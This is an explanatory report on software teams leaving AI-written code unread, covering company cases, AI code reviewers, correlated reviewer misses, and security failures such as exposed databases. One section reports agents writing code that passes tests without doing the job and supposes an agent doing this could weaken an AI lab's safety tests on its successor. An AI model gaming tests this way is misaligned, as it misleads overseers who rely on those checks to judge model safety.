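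Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) calls it striking that a team building security infrastructure would treat human review as an obstacle. It argues that the practice inverts how responsibility for software is assigned, and that existing regulation is not ready for this. Under StrongDM's rules, nobody can vouch for a particular line of code, though employees can vouch for the specification and the test results.

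### OpenAI's project with optional review

An OpenAI team started with an empty project in late August 2025 and a rule that people would write none of the code. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, reports that five months later the project had about a million lines, all written by OpenAI's Codex, including the tests and documentation. Three engineers, later seven, had merged about 1,500 pull requests. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had used the product, and a few outsiders were testing it. The "harness" is everything the team built around the agents to guide and check them.

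People could review pull requests but did not have to, and the team gradually moved almost all review to other agents. Agents often merged their own changes. The engineers decided what to build, turned users' feedback into requirements, and judged whether the result met them. Lopopolo does not say how many pull requests a person read. ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code*, a second-hand account, lists "zero human code reviews" as one of the team's two core constraints, which is stricter than the policy Lopopolo describes.

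Unlike Sumner, this team could just about have read everything, but they would have had no time for anything else. At 400 lines an hour, a million lines would take 2,500 hours to read, or about 21 forty-hour weeks for each of the three original engineers, and the project had been running for about 22 weeks. Lopopolo estimates that they built the product in a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, and they could not have come close to that speed if they had read all the code.

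The team later lost some of the time it had saved. Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the project, including bad ones, and the engineers came to spend every Friday, a fifth of their working week, cleaning up. They then wrote their preferences down as rules and set agents to find and repair violations. Lopopolo says that most of the resulting pull requests can be reviewed in under a minute and merged automatically. A person reading 400 lines an hour gets through fewer than seven lines in a minute, so either these changes are tiny or the reviewers are not reading them closely.

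Lopopolo defends merging with few checks by arguing that agents can correct mistakes with little effort, while waiting for people holds up the work. He accepts that this would be irresponsible for a team that produces code slowly. The argument is reasonable for a trial product whose users are mostly colleagues, but it depends on mistakes being reversible, and correcting the code does not recover leaked data. Lopopolo also warns that other teams should not expect the same results without a similar investment, and that nobody yet knows whether a program built this way will stay coherent over several years. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, recommends the less ambitious goal of directing people's attention to where it matters most, without necessarily trying to eliminate the need for it.

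### Why the published cases are mostly successes

Sumner planned the port as a week-long test and did not expect it to work. If it had failed, he might well have deleted it and gone back to fixing bugs, leaving little to write about. Other engineers may have abandoned similar attempts without telling anyone, so three successes don't show how often such attempts succeed.

The writers also have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, who discloses this at the top of his post. Lopopolo's employer sells Codex, and McCarthy's team promotes its own tools for building software this way. All three report problems, which makes their accounts more believable, but they chose which ones to describe. They also wrote early. Sumner published eight weeks after the merge, and code that is hard to maintain may take years to cause trouble.

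Few teams could copy them exactly. The port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, and McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI has room to improve. The cases show that skilled engineers with large budgets can produce working software while leaving most of the code unread, but they are not evidence that a small company can stop reading its code without building comparable checks.

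### What "approved" means at Google and Anthropic

The AI laboratories have published figures for how much of their code AI writes, but much less about who reads it. In *Cloud Next '26*, Pichai (2026) wrote in April that 75% of new code at Google was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* puts the share at 25% in October 2024. It also says that human developers "reviewed" the code, though Pichai wrote only that engineers had approved it.

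Pichai doesn't say whether approval means that a colleague studied the change or that the engineer who prompted the agent accepted its work. He gives no figures for review time or comments. He also doesn't give the current size of changes, so it is unclear whether they are still as short as the 24-line median that Sadowski and colleagues found.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May. This is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and the company considers it a conservative count. In January, a spokesperson had given Fortune (2026) a range of 70% to 90%, and about 90% for Claude Code itself.

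The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines measure quantity rather than quality. But lines are the right unit for estimating how much there is to read. A colleague who needed half an hour a day to read one engineer's code in 2024 would now need four hours to read it as closely. Anthropic says its engineers direct and review Claude's work, but that human review has become a bottleneck.

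Anthropic's main response has been automated review. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) reports that 16% of the company's pull requests used to receive substantive comments, and that 54% did once AI reviewers began examining nearly all of them. The second figure includes the AI reviewers' own comments, so it does not show whether people commented more or less than before. Approval was "still a human call", but the post does not specify how closely the approver had to read the code. In one example, the AI reviewer found that a one-line change, of a kind that normally gets a quick approval, would have broken a live service's login system. The engineer said afterwards that they would have missed it.

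By July, one Anthropic team was leaving the review of some production code entirely to AI. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Willison asked whether a person reviewed every line of Claude Code. Cat Wu replied that a designated owner manually reviews all the most critical changes to the core, while Claude alone reviews a growing share of changes to the "outer layers". She did not say how much of the code the outer layers include. The table shows how much these statements leave unanswered.

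| Code | Who approves it | What people read |
|---|---|---|
| New code at Google, April 2026 | Engineers | Not stated |
| Anthropic pull requests, March 2026 | A person | Not stated |
| Critical core changes to Claude Code, July 2026 | The code's owner | The owner reviews all changes |
| Outer layers of Claude Code, July 2026 | Not stated | Some changes get only AI review |

The Claude Code team took more than six months to reach this point. People reviewed everything at first, then stopped for particular files once the AI reviewer seemed to be catching every problem there. When a change causes an incident, the team adds that change to a set of examples used to test the reviewer. This is more careful than dropping review just because the queue is too long. But the evidence that the reviewer catches everything comes largely from when people were still checking its work. Once they stop, the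 team may learn of a missed fault only when it causes visible trouble.

### Code that trains and tests later models

Unread code poses an added risk at an AI laboratory, because the laboratory's software trains its models and tests whether they are safe. Anthropic does not break down its 80% figure by purpose, so the share of training and testing code that Claude writes is unknown. Claude does work on these systems. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers running them, and in about two hours Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix. At OpenAI, agents wrote the evaluation programs for Lopopolo's project, though he does not say that they wrote any for OpenAI's models.

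If an agent writes a program to test whether a new model will help someone build a weapon, and the program counts every crashed test as a refusal, the model will look safer than it is. Customers complain when an online shop's checkout breaks, but a faulty safety test can produce a reassuring number that nobody has a reason to question. This takes only an ordinary bug, which a person reading the program might notice.

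A model's own tendencies could also affect the code it writes. StrongDM's agents wrote code that passed tests without doing the job. An agent that did the same while building an AI lab's safety tests could weaken the checks on its successor. Anthropic warns that the rare misaligned behaviour in current models could become more frequent, and less well understood, as models build later ones. If Claude wrote the code and another copy of Claude reviews it, the reviewer may share the weakness that produced the fault. A human reviewer also makes mistakes, but is less likely to make the same ones.

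Anthropic calculated that if its AI reviewer had checked every past change, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, all of which had passed the checks in place at the time. For ordinary faults, adding an AI reviewer may therefore do more good than asking tired engineers to read faster. The calculation doesn't show that the company could safely remove the human reviewer, because it didn't count the bugs that people would have caught and the AI would have missed.

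Laboratories could apply the Claude Code team's division of labour to this problem by giving training and safety-testing code a named owner who must read every change. The team's example of code with such an owner was Claude Code's system prompt, the instructions the model receives at the start of each session.

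## Tests, specifications and AI reviewers in place of reading

Teams that stop reading their code still check it, mainly with tests, written specifications and AI reviewers. Each catches some faults with less effort than human review, but misses others.

Suppose the programmer at the online shop asks her agent for a function that refunds an order. The function sends money back to the customer's card, never refunds more than the customer paid, and passes all its tests. But only staff are supposed to issue refunds, and the function has no permission check. Any customer who finds the right web address can refund an order and keep the goods.

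### Automated tests

A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Tests are easy to repeat, so they are good for catching changes that break working code. The shop's tests try a full refund, a partial refund and one that is too large, always from a manager's account, and all three pass. The team could also measure test coverage, the share of lines that run during testing. But coverage only counts lines that exist, so it can reach 100% even when a necessary check is missing.

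Tests also miss faults that appear only on rare inputs. For *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language to generate versions of the same program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed a screening of 200 random tests, but 21 of those failed at least once when run on a million random inputs. This is expected, since a fault that affects one input in a thousand has an 82% chance of going undetected in 200 random tests.

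When the same agent writes the code and the tests, the tests may repeat the code's mistakes. An agent that reads the refund function before testing it may assume the function is correct and add a test in which a customer's refund succeeds. A programmer who later adds the missing permission check will see that test fail and may think she has broken something. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an experiment in which the share of faults caught by generated tests fell from 25% to about 14% when the tests were generated from faulty code.

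The agent could instead write the tests from the requirements, without seeing the code. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five language models did this for a small sample of ten real bugs, and their expected results matched the requirements more closely than they matched the existing program. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that written descriptions improved fault detection, but not enough to make the tests reliable, so a person still had to check the expected results. People may not do this well, since programmers are bad at judging the expected results that models write and too sure of their judgement, according to *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026).

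### Specifications approved before coding

A person can also approve a specification of what the program should do before the agent writes any code. LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) describes this as a move from checking finished code to checking intent. A page of requirements takes less time to read than a thousand lines of code, and a mistake found then is easy to correct. People also seem willing to review plans, since Claude Code users rejected its plans far more often than its permission requests.

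The specification for the refund function might read, "Staff can refund an order in full or in part." A shop manager would take this to mean that nobody else can, but a function that lets everyone issue refunds also satisfies it. Ron and colleagues traced some of their programs' failures to a similar gap. The specification left open which of two methods to use for comparing an angle with a limit, and the methods gave different answers when the angle was very close to the limit.

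Most of the faulty programs had a different error. The specification required them to work out whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many agents used the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them. Someone could have approved that part of the specification and still received a faulty program. In the logs that Tang and colleagues studied, developers complained most often about agents breaking explicit instructions.

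### Type checks and formal proofs

A type checker examines code without running it and rejects operations on the wrong kind of value, such as a name used as a refund amount. It covers the whole program, including lines that no test runs. It would normally accept the shop's refund function, because every value in it is the right kind.

The shop could, however, design its types to prevent the fault. Suppose the function needs a "refund permit" as an input, and only the code that checks for staff can create one. A version that skips the check will then fail to compile. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, recommends type systems and other constraints that make incorrect behaviour impossible to express, though its article is an opinion piece with no data. Somebody also has to think of the permission rule before building it into a type.

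A formal proof can establish that a property holds for every possible input. The shop's property would be:

for every person p and order o: if refund(p, o) succeeds, then p is a member of staff

A program called a proof checker verifies each step, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an agent wrote the proof. The team could leave both the code and the proof unread as long as someone read the property. But the agent could write a valid proof of a different property, such as that refunds never exceed payments, and the fault would remain. The proof also depends on assumptions, such as the list of staff being correct. Much of what people want from software, such as ease of use, is hard to state as a property.

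### How many faults AI reviewers find

An AI reviewer reads the diff, and sometimes the rest of the project, and posts comments as a colleague would. It could catch the refund fault by comparing the refund function with the shop's other payment functions, which all check permissions, even if nobody had written a test or a type for the rule. These reviewers have spread quickly, reaching about 84% of pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied.

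In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 known defects from 11 open-source Python projects. They traced each defect to the pull request that introduced it and gave that pull request to the reviewer. The best systems found about a third of the defects, including nearly half of the high-severity ones and about a quarter of the medium-severity ones. These systems used GPT-5.2 or the smaller GPT-5-mini, with instructions to criticise and revise their own reviews.

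Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the defects, although 78% of its comments were useful by the researchers' measure. A team that judged the product by its comments would greatly overestimate how many defects it finds.

These figures are hard to turn into a general detection rate. Each pull request had one labelled defect, so a reviewer that found a different real fault got no credit for detection. The projects' own checks had also missed these defects, which suggests they were hard to find. But the researchers discarded defects that a language model judged impossible to spot from the code. They didn't test human reviewers on the same pull requests, so the results don't show whether people would have done better.

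Other measurements fall in a similar range. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that AI tools identified about 40% of a set of issues that people had raised in real reviews. Anthropic estimated that its own reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents. The three figures measure different things, and newer models may do better, but none of them supports treating an AI review that finds no problems as proof that a change is sound.

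AI reviewers find faults like the refund one difficult because nothing in the function's own lines is wrong, and the evidence of a missing check lies in other files. In *Beyond Blind Spots* (2025), models judging programs in COBOL, an old language still common in business systems, often missed faults that depended on distant parts of the code. Giving the reviewer more to read may not solve this. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) reports that adding whole files in an unstructured way made models worse at finding issues that depend on context. Agarwal and colleagues cite research in which AI reviews of agent-written pull requests focused more on style than on deeper concerns.

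### False alarms and ignored comments

AI reviewers also criticise correct code, and each false alarm takes up some of the attention that these tools are meant to save. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate prompts can make this worse and lead a model to give a persuasive explanation for a wrong judgement. By Pereira and colleagues' measure, 22% of Gemini Code Assist's comments were not useful, but that share depends on who is judging. When three expert developers labelled 60 comments from another AI reviewer, agreement between each pair of developers ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement.

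Developers act on AI comments less often than on human ones. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, cite research in which developers accepted only a minority of suggestions from CodeRabbit's reviewer, and other studies in which they adopted AI suggestions on agent-written changes far less often than human suggestions. Adoption is a rough measure of quality, since a developer in a hurry may ignore a correct warning. It is also hard to count. Zhong and colleagues count a suggestion as adopted if a later commit changes the exact line it was attached to, which misses fixes made elsewhere.

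Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identified 2.8 million agent-written pull requests on GitHub from January 2024 to April 2026, and found an AI review on 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. In about five out of six of the reviewed pull requests, the same product wrote and reviewed the change, as when GitHub Copilot reviews its own pull request.

The products showed no obvious leniency towards their own work. Three of the four comparable products left 58% to 65% more comments on average on their own changes, though a few heavily discussed pull requests accounted for most of the gap. The changes also differed in size, language and project. The researchers had no record of which faults the code contained, so the comment counts don't show whether the reviews were good.

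### When the writer and reviewer miss the same faults

A second check adds less protection if it tends to miss the same faults as the first. Suppose two checks each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, the second overlooks 20% of the faults that got past the first, and together they miss 4%. If they fail on exactly the same faults, they still miss 20%, and the second check has added nothing. The general formula is:

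share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Here m is the share that each check misses, and r is the correlation between their misses, which runs from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With m at 20%, this gives:

| Correlation | Missed by both | Faults left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 40 |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 120 |
| 1 | 20% | 200 |

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a writer and reviewer from the same model family will have strongly correlated misses, because they share design and training data. Without a specification, the reviewer also has nothing to check the code against. For example, an agent might leave out a permission check because it assumed that an earlier step had confirmed the user was staff. A reviewer built on the same model could easily make the same assumption.

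*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closest to measuring this overlap between reviewers. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, a third of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. Pairs of reviews by the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, compared with 37% to 46% for pairs by different models. One Claude review found 56 errors. Adding a second Claude review raised the total to 64, while adding a GPT-5.4 review instead raised it to 85.

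Some of that gain came from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, since it found 64 errors by itself. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not significant. The counts for the mixed pair imply a correlation of about 0.3 between the two models' misses. If the checks in the table had the same correlation, together they would miss about 9% of faults, more than twice the ideal figure but less than half of what one check would miss.

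Reviewing in a fresh session, with no memory of writing the work, had little apparent effect on which errors Claude found. Using a different model may therefore help more than starting a new session with the same one. But this is weak evidence from a single author, who used a program to match findings to errors and could not verify the original records of the Claude reviews. On the code alone, a fresh Claude session also scored slightly higher overall than GPT-5.4.

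Larger studies have measured how often AI systems make the same mistakes when they write code, though this evidence bears only indirectly on review. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming problems, then combined the programs by majority vote. Voting achieved only 43% to 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model had written all of them. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

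Combining programs still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues found that majority voting in groups of three cut the average number from 387 to 131. But using better models may not make failures more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

People make correlated mistakes too. Ron and colleagues repeated a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 human programmers each wrote a version of the same missile program. Those versions also failed together more often than chance would predict. Some faults are hard for everyone, so a human reviewer isn't fully independent of an AI writer. None of these studies measured how often people and models miss the same fault.

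### Staged release and monitoring

A team can also release a change to a small share of its users, watch for problems, and withdraw it if any appear. Adams and colleagues describe this as routine at Meta, alongside review and testing. Charity Majors, chief technology officer of the monitoring company Honeycomb, argues in LeadDev's article that developers increasingly check code this way instead of reading it line by line.

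Real use exposes crashes, slow pages and combinations of events that nobody thought to test. Rare faults take a lot of traffic to appear. If a fault affects one request in 100,000, a trial of 10,000 requests has less than a 10% chance of triggering it.

The shop's refund fault might never show up as an error, because the refunds succeed. The shop could set an alarm for refunds that staff did not issue, but anyone who thought of that would probably have asked for the permission check in the first place. Reverting the change would not recover the money already refunded.

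### The comparison with compilers and libraries

The best argument for leaving agent-written code unread is that programmers already depend on a lot of code they have never read. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run, and hardly anyone inspects the result. Most programs also use libraries of ready-made code, which are often much larger than the program itself. Programmers trust both because they have been tested and used for a long time. On this view, source code is becoming another layer that people can ignore, and they would lose little by not reading it because reviewers rarely caught deep faults.

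The comparison with compilers has a serious weakness, because nothing defines which program a prompt must produce. A programming language defines what each line of source code must do, so a programmer who writes a permission check can expect it to be in the compiled program, and if it's missing, the compiler has a bug. But functions with and without the check would both satisfy the prompt "Let staff refund orders", and an agent given that prompt twice might write one of each. Programmers who ignore the compiler's output have also usually read the source code that determines it, while vibe coders haven't read the code that determines what their program does.

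Thousands of programs use the same code from a popular library, so someone is likely to find and report a fault, and everyone can then use the fix. The refund function runs in only one shop, so fewer people are likely to find its faults. Even wide use doesn't guarantee that a flaw is found quickly. The Heartbleed flaw was in OpenSSL, an encryption library that a large share of websites relied on, for about two years before its disclosure in 2014.

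A year of use without trouble only tests what people happened to do in that year, so a defender of unread code can't rely on it alone to show that agent-written code has earned trust in the same way. Letting a detailed specification take over the role of source code would save little effort, because a specification precise enough to settle every case would take nearly as much care to read as the code. The comparison works best for jobs like the translation of Bun, where the old program already defined most of the right answers, and much less well for new rules about who may do what.

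### Reading according to risk

A team can have people read the changes that could do the most damage and leave the rest to tools. The shop's programmer would read the refund function but not an agent's restyling of the product page. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reports that developers want AI to flag risky changes but do not want it to merge code or take final responsibility.

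It is hard to know which changes are risky without reading them. A team can estimate the risk from which files a change touches and how often similar changes have caused trouble, among other signs. Meta's system relies partly on a risk score of this kind. By default, only the safest 5% of changes that people submit can skip the usual review before merging. For automated jobs with a good record, including no incidents in the past 60 days, the limit is the safest 50%. An AI reviewer must also classify everything in the change as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

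These signals can still mislead. Meta's list of safe changes includes removing unused code and reorganising code without altering its behaviour. If an agent tidied the refund function by deleting a seemingly redundant permission check, the change could appear to be either kind. A person or another AI system would have to read the code to find out whether its behaviour had changed.

A risk score also misses some dangerous changes. In Adams and colleagues' example, 40% of the changes that cause incidents fall outside the group rated riskiest, so nobody would read them. Human reviewers might have missed them anyway, since experts at Meta who examined the incidents in the study apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have detected any of them. But the experts were judging in hindsight and considered only faults that had caused a recognised incident.

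A team can check its own risk ratings by reading a random sample of the changes it has rated as safe. If reviewers read 300 carefully and find no serious faults, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the changes rated as safe contain a serious fault that its reviewers would notice. Among 100,000 such changes, almost 1,000 could still have one. Sampling takes little time, though, and gives reviewers regular practice at reading code.

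The damage a change could do is often easier to judge than the chance that it is wrong, because the damage depends on what the code can reach. The shop could move the permission check into a separate service that controls all payments and rejects any refund that staff did not request. Agents could then write the rest of the shop's code without being able to remove the check, as long as they could not change the service or use a staff account. People would still need to read the payment service and every change to it.

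## Failures in code that nobody had read

The refund function with no permission check is an invented example, but real applications have failed in much the same way. In the two best-documented cases, people used AI tools to build working websites whose databases let strangers read private records. The published accounts cover the failures in detail but include much less about whether anyone had read the code.

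### Databases that anyone could open

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted wide attention in early 2026. Its founder said he had vibe-coded it and wrote on X, "I didn't write a single line of code for @moltbook." *Hacking Moltbook* reports that researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, browsed the site as ordinary visitors on 31 January and within minutes found the key to its database in the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser.

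Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a database host. Supabase intends this kind of key to be public, because separate rules, called row-level security, decide which records each visitor may see or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so the key gave access to everything in the database. Wiz could read 35,000 email addresses, 4,060 private conversations (some of which contained keys to other services) and 1.5 million tokens that would let an attacker take over agents' accounts. It could also rewrite other people's posts. Moltbook's team secured the database within three hours of Wiz's report, but needed four rounds of fixes because the first ones left some tables or functions open. Wiz does not report that anyone misused the data.

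The founder said he wrote none of the code, but he may have read some of it, since people also use "vibe coding" for work they check. Someone who read only the website's code could have missed the fault, because a public key is normal there. A reader who knew Supabase would probably have checked the database rules and noticed there were none. Requesting the database's records without logging in would also have exposed the problem, without anyone reading the code.

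The same fault had appeared a year earlier in sites built with Lovable, a service that creates whole web applications from a description. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) describes editing one request from his browser and obtaining about 500 users' email addresses from a Lovable-built site. He and a colleague then ran a script on 1,645 projects, mostly from Lovable's public showcase. It found 303 database addresses with inadequate access rules across 170 projects (10.3%), exposing names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to paid services. The script checked only homepages, so it could have missed other faults.

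Palmer worked for Replit, a Lovable competitor, but an engineer at another company independently found the same weakness and extracted people's home addresses and debts. Lovable added a security scan in April 2025, but according to Palmer, it checked only whether a database had any rules, not whether they were right. A month later, he could still mark a payment as made by adding a record to the first site. Lovable disputes that the flaw is its own. NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the US government's entry for the flaw, records the company's position that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data.

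Palmer suspected that many of the builders did not understand the database settings, but he does not report asking them what code they had read. If he was right, reading the code would not have helped them much, but a safer default might have. Wiz recommends that AI tools turn on row-level security whenever they create a Supabase database, which would have closed Moltbook's tables to strangers even if nobody had read the code.

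Amazon's outages of March 2026 did far more damage, but they are weaker evidence. Michels and colleagues report that an outage on 2 March cost about 120,000 orders, and that an internal document linked a recent series of incidents to "Gen-AI assisted changes". Amazon publicly disputed that AI was the cause and blamed misconfigured access controls. Then, for 90 days, it required two people to review each change to about 335 critical systems. Its managers evidently thought more review would help, but this account does not show whether engineers had read the changes behind the outages.

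A smaller failure, in Bun, is more clearly linked to code going unread. An agent had left a placeholder number in the code, labelled as temporary. Anyone who read that line would probably have questioned it, but Sumner could not have read every line in the time he had.

### Faster at first, more complex later

A few failures can't show whether AI tools make code worse in general. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined 806 open-source projects, identified by their Cursor configuration files, that had adopted Cursor, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025. It matched them with 1,380 projects that had similar recent activity but never adopted Cursor, and used the difference-in-differences method to compare how the two groups changed.

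Adopters made 55% more commits than expected in the first month and 14.5% more in the second, but the gain in speed then disappeared. The effects on quality lasted. After adoption, the code scanner SonarQube gave 30.3% more warnings on average, and its measure of complexity was 41.6% higher. That measure rises when code is harder to follow, for example when conditions are nested inside other conditions.

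A larger program gives a scanner more to flag, so more warnings don't necessarily mean worse code. When the researchers used a second model to account for program size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher. The increase in complexity is therefore better evidence that the code itself had changed. In the model, complexity also appears to slow later work, but it would have to increase about threefold to cancel Cursor's early benefit. The researchers therefore suspect that many developers stopped using Cursor.

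The study did not measure whether anyone read the code, and a project could adopt Cursor and still have someone read every line. The effects on quality were stronger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor files made at least 80% of the commits. This supports the link between Cursor and quality, but such projects may also have had fewer colleagues available to review the work.

The data end in August 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models. Complexity scores may also overstate the harm, since developers in Borg and colleagues' experiment had no more trouble changing code written with AI than code written without it. Duplicated code did not rise significantly among adopters. Michels and colleagues cite an analysis by GitClear, a company that sells code analytics, in which duplication rose about fourfold between 2021 and 2024, but AI may not be the only cause of that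 rise.

### Code that works but isn't secure

Researchers can test security more directly by asking an agent for a feature, without mentioning security, and then attacking the result. Zhao, Wang and colleagues did this in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), using 186 features that human programmers had once written insecurely. The best agent they tested, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote code that worked for 57% of the features, but code that both worked and was secure for only 11.8%.

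The gap between working code and secure code remains wide for models released in 2026. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks, three for each of 150 real vulnerabilities: filling in a function, writing whole files, and rebuilding a larger part of the program. The six models tested produced working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that was both working and secure, at 25.1%.

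In one task, Kimi K3 rebuilt a component that imports archives of data. Its code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests because it read uploaded files in a way that let an attacker create objects inside the program. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol read the files with a safe version of the same tool. A reviewer who knew the tool would probably have recognised the dangerous choice, which was in a single line, but a user who only ran the program would have had no reason to suspect it.

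The models did best at memory safety, where 34.3% of attempts produced working and secure code. Memory safety usually depends on a check inside the code that the agent is writing. The models did much worse when security depended on a rule that nobody had stated. They produced working and secure code in 18.3% of attempts on access control and only 0.7% of attempts on tasks about which data to withhold. The faults at Moltbook and in the Lovable sites also involved unstated rules.

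These rates do not show how much everyday code is insecure, because Wu and colleagues chose vulnerabilities that had needed long fixes in large programs and built each task around a place where the original code was vulnerable. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen model helped write the tests. Qwen was also one of the six models tested, though it ranked in the middle.

Agents score much higher on other tests. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 produced correct and secure code in 61% of attempts on BaxBench, a set of tasks that involve building small web services, though the paper's sample was small. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026), Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 wrote correct and secure solutions to about 87% of the short exercises taken from a test called CWEval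 when the prompt emphasised security.

| Source | Average length of code to write | Model | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 175 lines | Claude 4 Sonnet | 11.8% |
| Wu and colleagues | 155 to 4,120 lines, depending on the type of task | Claude Fable 5 | 25.1% |
| *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* | Small web service | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% |
| Al Mamun and Uddin | About 10 lines | Claude Sonnet 5.5, with a security prompt | About 87% |

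The choice of tasks and the prompt probably explain more of these differences than length does. In Wu and colleagues' test, agents that rebuilt a large part of a program were at least as likely to produce working and secure code as those that filled in one function. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt asking for secure code, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, though DeepSeek V4 Pro's barely changed.

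An unnoticed flaw can also lead an agent to write a new one, especially when the agent has to write very similar code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects. Agents were given each task in two versions of the project, one where similar existing code was secure and one where it was insecure. The share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower, on average, when the existing code was insecure. In a separate test with web services, insecure neighbouring programs lowered the share by only 3.4 points.

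### Code that nobody can explain

Code that works and resists attack can still cause trouble later because nobody on the team understands it. Margaret-Anne Storey, a software engineering researcher, calls this loss of understanding "cognitive debt". Unlike technical debt, which comes from shortcuts that make code harder to change, cognitive debt can build up even when the code is tidy.

Someone who writes code by hand learns why each part is there and which other approaches failed. A reviewer learns some of this. If an agent writes the code and nobody reads it, nobody learns any of it, which can do harm only when the program fails or needs changes.

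Suppose the online shop's agent has written one piece of code to calculate tax at the checkout and another for refunds. When the tax rate changes, the programmer asks the agent to update the checkout. The new total is correct, so she releases the change, and the shop starts refunding the wrong amount. She might have avoided this if she had known there were two calculations.

Repairs can take longer when nobody has read the code. Reading a 5,000-line component at 300 lines an hour takes almost 17 hours. A team that skipped this reading when the agent wrote the code may have to do it after a failure, while customers wait. If the team deletes the component before it fails, it avoids the reading altogether.

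The best reason not to worry too much about cognitive debt is that an agent can also explain and repair code on request, which may be enough for many faults. But code often shows how something works but not why anyone wanted it that way, so an agent may have to guess the reason. A person who doesn't know the code will also find it hard to tell whether the explanation is right.

Shen and Tamkin's trial supports the first step of the argument, that people who delegate coding understand less of the result. According to Michels and colleagues, the four participants who delegated most heavily averaged below 40% on the quiz, while the five who asked follow-up questions and requested explanations averaged above 65%. The trial doesn't show what problems the lost understanding would cause a team months later.

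Teams struggled with unfamiliar code before coding agents too, because programmers leave and forget their own work. But when nobody has read the code, the team may not understand it even on the first day, while the person who requested it is still there.

### Whether the lack of reading caused the failures

Unread code can fail for reasons that have little to do with the lack of review. People wrote insecure code long before agents did, and reviewers often missed it. Zhao and colleagues drew their tasks from more than 20,000 commits that fixed vulnerabilities in open-source projects over ten years, mostly before coding agents existed. At the company that told its engineers to double their output, human review became thinner, but engineers did not revert a larger share of changes.

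The builder's inexperience may matter more than the failure to read the code. Michels and colleagues describe a founder without technical training who advertised that he had built a paid service, Enrichlead, with no handwritten code. Within 48 hours, people were exploiting its exposed keys and bypassing its paywall, and he soon shut it down. Even if he had read every line, he might not have recognised either fault. An experienced programmer might have asked the model for secure code. Wu and colleagues found that a reminder to do this helped most of the models they tried it on.

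An invented example shows how inexperience can distort a comparison. Suppose experts get better code from an agent because they ask for the right things, and also catch more faults when they read it:

| Builder | Faulty changes per 100, unread | Faulty changes per 100, after the builder reads them |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 20 | 18 |
| Expert | 10 | 5 |

Code that beginners built without reading it had 15 more faulty changes than code that experts built and read. Reading removed only two of the beginners' faulty changes and five of the experts', so most of the difference came from who the builders were.

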